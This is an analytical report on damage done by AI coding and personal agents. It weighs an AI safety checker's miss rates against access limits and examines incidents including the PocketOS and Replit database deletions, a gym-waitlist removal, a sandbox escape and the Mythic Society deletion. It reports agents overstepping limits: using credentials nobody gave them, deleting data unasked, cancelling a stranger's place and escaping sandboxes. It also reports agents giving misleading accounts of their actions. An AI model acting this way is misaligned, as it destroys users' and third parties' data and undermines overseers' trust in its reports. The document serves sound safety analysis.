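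Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the miss rate in ordinary use. Apollo designed the attacks to find the checker's weaknesses, and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the checker may do better on everyday mistakes. But everyday overstepping can be harder to recognize than an attack, because it often looks like a reasonable step toward what the user wanted. The test doesn't show whether the miss rate in ordinary use is higher or lower than 7 percent.

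A company can't predict damage from a checker's miss rate alone, even an accurate one, because damage also depends on how often its agents attempt something dangerous. A checker that misses 7 percent of dangerous actions lets through fewer than one if 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, but 14 if 200 are. Switching to a model that oversteps more often could therefore undo the benefit of a better checker.

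A company also cannot simply multiply the agent's failure rate by the checker's to estimate how often both will fail. That assumes the checker is equally likely to miss any dangerous action, but if one model wrongly classes an action as reasonable, another may well do the same. People and the checker shared blind spots in the tester trial, and two language models may share more.

The number of blocked actions is a poor substitute for these measurements. At the software company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the checker is useful. This figure shows that the checker blocks actions, but not how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous actions it allowed.

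### Whether 99 percent is good enough

Willison argues in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his blog posts, that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade". He therefore wants limits that hold whatever the model does, such as removing one part of the lethal trifecta. He also recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits.

An article in *The Economist* recommended that AI developers think like Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength because they couldn't trust the quality of their iron. Willison argued that this approach doesn't suit security, because flaws in iron occur at random, while an attacker looks for the weakest point.

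Some Anthropic staff think their product has largely addressed Willison's concerns. In July, Cat Wu told him that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" and that the main risks were far lower than with an average human reviewer. A colleague, Thariq Shihipar, said the company should have called its August article "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Willison pointed to the 11 percent of dangerous commands that auto mode allowed and asked for more independent confirmation. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack that arrives through a malicious software package. He wrote that leading models had become very good at getting through firewalls when they trust the source of their instructions, so he wanted to work harder on practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

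The developers' strongest argument for auto mode is that a checker people leave on may prevent more damage than a limit they remove. Many users had already switched off their approval prompts, and strict designs such as CaMeL can leave more than half of the work unfinished. This is a good reason to use auto mode instead of no safeguard, but it doesn't show that a checker can replace access limits where a company can impose them.

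Much of the disagreement depends on whether someone is looking for failures. When an agent makes a mistake or oversteps, usually nobody has chosen the moment or the method, so the Victorian approach makes sense. A checker that stops nine in ten equally harmful mistakes prevents about nine-tenths of the damage. But an attacker can keep trying until something works, then use it against everyone with the same setup. An agent that keeps looking for a way around a block falls between these cases, because it also tries repeatedly but means no harm.

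The acceptable failure rate also depends on the size of the possible loss. A 1 percent failure rate is tolerable for edits that a developer can reverse in a minute, but far too high for actions that could delete a company's only copy of its customer records. Anthropic's written advice reflects this more than its staff's remarks do. The August article says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

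That advice relies on the same human attention that failed in Anthropic's trial, and it works only if the change can't be made before the review. An agent that holds a production credential can make the change without waiting for review if the checker wrongly classifies it as routine.

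## Would narrower access have prevented the accidents on record?

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The agent used a credential that nobody had meant to give it, so better limits on access could have stopped the deletion. In other accidents, the agent misused access it needed for its job. To tell the two kinds apart, it helps to ask what the agent could reach, what it did, which limit would have stopped it, and what made recovery possible.

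### Nine seconds at PocketOS

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the accident. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them.

The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

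PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The token could also delete volumes, which Crane says he didn't know. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface that lets programs give Railway instructions, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. This took nine seconds. The volume held both live customer data and its backups, so the backups disappeared too, and the newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old.

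The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane restored the old copy and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and quotes him as replying that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". But the same kind of request had already deleted another customer's data. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes using one on April 13 to delete one of two conflicting volumes and picking the wrong one. A Railway employee replied that such requests delete data immediately and permanently. antjanlaban seems to have made the mistake without an agent's help, so the weakness was a danger to anyone with a token.

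### Where the accounts disagree

Crane wrote his account roughly 30 hours after the deletion, when he still thought the data might be gone. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which he wrote after the company had recovered the data.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane says that every Railway token has full power over an account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also offers tokens that cover a single workspace, project or environment, and PocketOS's token had the broadest access. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

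Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the backups. Crane quotes Railway's own documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster copies at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. If so, Railway had a way to recover the data all along but couldn't tell Crane so for more than a day.

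Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says Railway restored it "apparently in full" and quotes a message in which Crane expresses relief but doesn't say whether every record was restored. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* says Railway restored the data from its disaster backups on Sunday evening, but that a three-month gap remained. Crane had used a three-month-old copy before Railway's recovery, so the reported gap probably comes from his earlier account.

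### Testing each limit against the deletion

Credential isolation would have worked only if it had covered a token that the team had forgotten about, and teams normally isolate the keys they expect their agent to use. The token's location also matters, because a sandbox limited to the project's folder would have hidden the token only if it was stored elsewhere. Abdelwahab says it was on the user's machine, while AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a copy of a news article, says the agent found it by scanning the company's code. If it was inside the project, somebody would have had to search the code for secrets before the agent started work.

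Blocking the agent's connection to Railway would have stopped the request in either case, if the staging task didn't need Railway. If it did, a proxy that supplied the token for the task could also have supplied it for the deletion.

Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through its official connector, which leaves no tokens on disk. Abdelwahab writes that the connector's fixed set of tools means "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This overstates the protection, because the PocketOS agent called the API directly with an old token and could have done the same with the connector installed.

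A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion however it was used, but it's unclear whether PocketOS could have created one. Abdelwahab describes project tokens as limited to certain places, such as one environment, and mentions no limit on what they can do there. A token for the staging environment couldn't have deleted the live volume. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage its live website's domains, a token limited to the live environment might still have allowed the deletion. Crane's demand for tokens limited by type of action is therefore reasonable, even if he was wrong about which options existed.

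An approval prompt would have given somebody a chance to refuse the command. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. If it had asked, the person would have seen a long command containing the word "volumeDelete" and an ID. The word should have worried anyone, since the task didn't involve deleting anything. But nobody could have told from the ID that the volume held live data. The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, so any explanation it gave might have repeated that mistake. People in Anthropic's trial refused only about one in seven clearly dangerous commands, so a prompt could easily have failed to prevent the deletion.

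Watching the agent would have helped even less. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent and could do nothing. This isn't in Crane's own account, but nine seconds is hardly enough time to understand what is happening and stop it.

Crane wants Railway, the hosting company, to ask for confirmation by a route the agent can't use, such as a text message. That would be better than a prompt in the coding tool, because Railway can check which service uses a volume and name that service in the request. It would also protect customers from their own mistakes, such as the one on April 13.

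Written instructions didn't stop the agent from deleting the volume. Its rules forbade guessing, and also forbade running destructive commands in Git, the version control program, unless the user asked for them. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, so the Git rule as quoted didn't strictly cover the deletion, though its intention was plain. Crane is right that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing", but one failure doesn't show that they are useless, because nobody knows how many deletions they had prevented. In Kouremetis's security exercises, the strictest instructions cut cheating by about three-quarters.

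Separate backups largely determined how much harm the deletion did, though they wouldn't have prevented it. The rental businesses got working again with the three-month-old copy, and the rest of the data apparently came back from the disaster backups. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, as it already had for those made in its dashboard, so that customers can undo them. This may be the most useful change, because it works even when nobody has predicted which agent or token will cause trouble, although it doesn't help when an agent leaks data.

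### Two more accidents that narrower access could have prevented

Landes's *'I Violated Every Principle'* compares the PocketOS accident to one at Replit, an online coding service. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes. The agent could write to the live database during development, so a separate development database would have prevented the loss, and Replit separated the two afterwards. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

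In a case from November 2026 that didn't involve programming, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that he recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story as a public warning.

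Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, notes that nobody has disclosed which Claude model or product Baude used, or what went wrong. Claude may have misread the request, or its file tools may have had a bug. Narrower access would have helped in either case. The job needed only one set of notes, so Baude could have copied them to an otherwise empty folder and given Claude access only to that folder. An approval prompt would also have saved the files if he had read it, though it would have had to wait until he got back from lunch.

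A test copy has to be fully separate from the original. Cross also relays an unverified report from September that a developer told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 original files in 103 seconds, because a link between Windows folders led from the copy back to the originals.

### When the agent needs the access it misuses

Least privilege alone can't prevent an accident if the task requires the dangerous permission. In early 2026, Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, asked Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. According to Docker, he gave it permission to delete temporary Office files and nothing else. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, between 15,000 and 27,000 files.

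Taking away the agent's power to delete would have protected the photos, but it would also have stopped the agent from deleting the temporary Office files, which was part of its job. It would have been better for the agent to move unwanted files into a holding folder that Davidov could check before emptying. A limit on how many files the agent could delete would also have helped, since there are rarely thousands of temporary Office files.

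Davidov was lucky to recover the photos. According to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic's Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, they never reached the computer's trash, Apple's iCloud storage had already copied the deletion, and there was no local backup. Apple's support staff then pointed him to a feature that keeps deleted iCloud files for 30 days.

An Australian case was smaller but raised a harder problem, because the agent harmed a stranger. In August 2026, ABC News reported that a man it called Andrew had asked his AI assistant to book a gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking software that let it reserve classes months beyond the normal limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and, according to Android Authority, asked whether the assistant could move him up. It tested the software, found it could cancel other people's places, and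 removed the first person on the list, which moved Andrew up to third.

He asked the agent to undo the change, but ACS, an Australian technology association, reports that it couldn't. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* quotes the agent's explanation that the other person would "have to re-join themselves, which would put them at the back", and nobody appears to have told that person.

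The assistant needed Andrew's login to book anything, and he couldn't get one with fewer permissions. The Next Web reports that the gym's software checked who was allowed to book a class or join a waiting list, but not who was allowed to remove someone. The software company could have prevented the removal by adding that check. Andrew could have given the assistant a tool that only booked classes, instead of letting it send any request to the booking system, but few gym members would know how to build one.

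For most people, approval is the more practical safeguard. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) recommends that a person review an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users. It describes the removal as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says Andrew instructed the assistant to move him up, whereas Android Authority says he asked it a question, but in neither account did he give it permission to remove anyone.

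Companies can't count on the people who run outside agents to limit them. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, found in October that someone had retrieved customer records in bulk from an internal sales tool. A researcher later said that a security-testing agent had escaped its sandbox and done it unintentionally. WorkOS had no control over that sandbox, but it removed public access to its own tool once it noticed the problem. RMIT's *Anthropic's Claude hacks outside companies* describes how agents that OpenAI was evaluating also got into outside organizations' systems in July 2026.

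### Actions that a checker blocked, and one it didn't

Anthropic has described three internal near misses that auto mode's checker stopped. In one, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public site. In another, it chose an administrator's role just to read bills. In the third, which could have been the most expensive, Claude tried during a long session to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs running together on a cluster of computers. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of AI chips during training.

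Narrower access might have stopped all three accidents without a checker. A network rule could have blocked the public site, and the cloud account could have limited the roles Claude could grant. The third case is harder because an agent that manages training jobs may need to stop some of them. A login that covers only its user's jobs would help, as would a limit of, say, 20 pods at a time. Anthropic doesn't say whose jobs were at risk or which other limits were in place.

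Anthropic chose these examples to promote auto mode, and they don't show what the checker missed. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* describes a much worse result at the Mythic Society, a heritage organization in Bengaluru, India. On July 19, 2026, its project director was using Claude Code to clear an application's cache on a Windows computer. The agent worked in a Linux environment that could also reach the computer's Windows drives. It wrote a command that left the cache folder's name blank, so the command tried to delete everything it could reach.

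According to the post, the safety checker allowed the command. When the agent detected that files were disappearing and tried to stop the process, the checker blocked the agent twice, apparently because of a rule against interfering with running work. The deletion continued for four minutes until the director shut the environment down. The society lost about 15 percent of its archive, including the only photographs of some sites, and recovery software found nothing usable.

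This account comes from an independent blog, and its details need confirmation because part of its technical explanation is wrong. It says the command gained administrator rights as it deleted files, but deleting files can't grant those rights. If the main events happened as described, disconnecting the Windows drives would have protected everything stored on them, and an offline backup would have made the rest recoverable.

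| Case | What the agent could reach | What it did | What would have stopped it | What made recovery possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A forgotten token for the whole hosting account | Deleted the live database | A token for domains only, or no connection to the host | The host's copies at another site |
| Replit | The live database | Deleted it | A separate development database | Restoring an earlier version |
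| Baude | Many of his files | Deleted notes and a syllabus | A separate copy of one document | Dropbox |
| Family photos | A desktop, with power to delete | Deleted 15 years of photos | A holding folder, or a cap on deletions | iCloud's 30-day storage |
| Gym booking | The user's own login | Removed a stranger from a list | A check by the gym's software, or the user's approval | Nothing the agent could do |
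| Anthropic's training jobs | About 2,000 pods | Tried to kill processes | The checker did | No damage occurred |
| Mythic Society | Linux files and Windows drives | Deleted from both | Disconnected drives, for the files on them | Nothing for the lost records |

Narrower access would have prevented the loss at PocketOS, at Replit and in Baude's case, and would probably have reduced it at the Mythic Society. In the photo and gym cases, the user couldn't simply have withheld the permission, because the agent needed it to do the job. Everyone who recovered lost data used a copy that the agent hadn't destroyed.

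### What accident reports leave out

These cases don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents performed or how many accidents went unreported. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, a company that sells data security, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. If those were all the accidents, the rate would be about one in 5,000 for a million tasks, or one in 5 million for a billion tasks.

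People mostly publicize dramatic failures, and those who already have an audience get more attention. A developer whose agent looked for a token and didn't find one has nothing to report. Published accidents will therefore nearly always involve agents with broad access, even if most such agents never cause harm. The case for a narrower token at PocketOS rests on how the deletion worked rather than on this pattern, since Railway would have refused a request that the token didn't allow.

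Reports also tend to recommend limits in hindsight, such as keeping an agent away from a particular file, without counting the jobs those limits would have interrupted.

Many accounts of these accidents rely on the agent's own explanation, which is weak evidence of the cause. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had "violated every principle" it was given, and he presents this as a confession. But a language model bases such an answer on the conversation so far, including an angry user's question, and may have no record of what led to its earlier action. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* points out that agents run on the same obsequious models as chatbots. Claude told Baude that it had deleted his files through its "own carelessness", which doesn't identify what went wrong.

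Some parts of the agent's confession can be checked. Railway's response confirms the request that deleted the volume, and Crane could compare the quoted rules with his own settings. But asking the agent again can't establish whether it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A better test would be to recreate the environment with dummy data, give the agent the same task a few hundred times, and count how often it deletes the volume with and without each rule.

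Several records of one accident may all rest on a single account. The article in the AI Incident Database repeats most of Crane's claims and was written before Railway recovered the data. It dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the correct date, April 24. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The 30 hours seem to be the time between the deletion and Crane's post, and Railway later said it had recovered everything.

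It can be unclear whether an agent was involved at all. In October 2026, the finished edit of a Swedish television series was deleted weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites a newspaper's sources, who blamed an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Both accounts could be true if a person gave the agent too much access. In another case, a developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly wiping unsaved changes, then found that the cause was a tool the developer had built and left running.

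Hosting companies could provide some of the missing numbers. Railway now holds deletions for 48 hours, so it could publish how many deletions its customers make and how many they undo. To compare agents with people, it would also have to tell agents' requests from people's, which it can't do reliably while agents use their owners' tokens.
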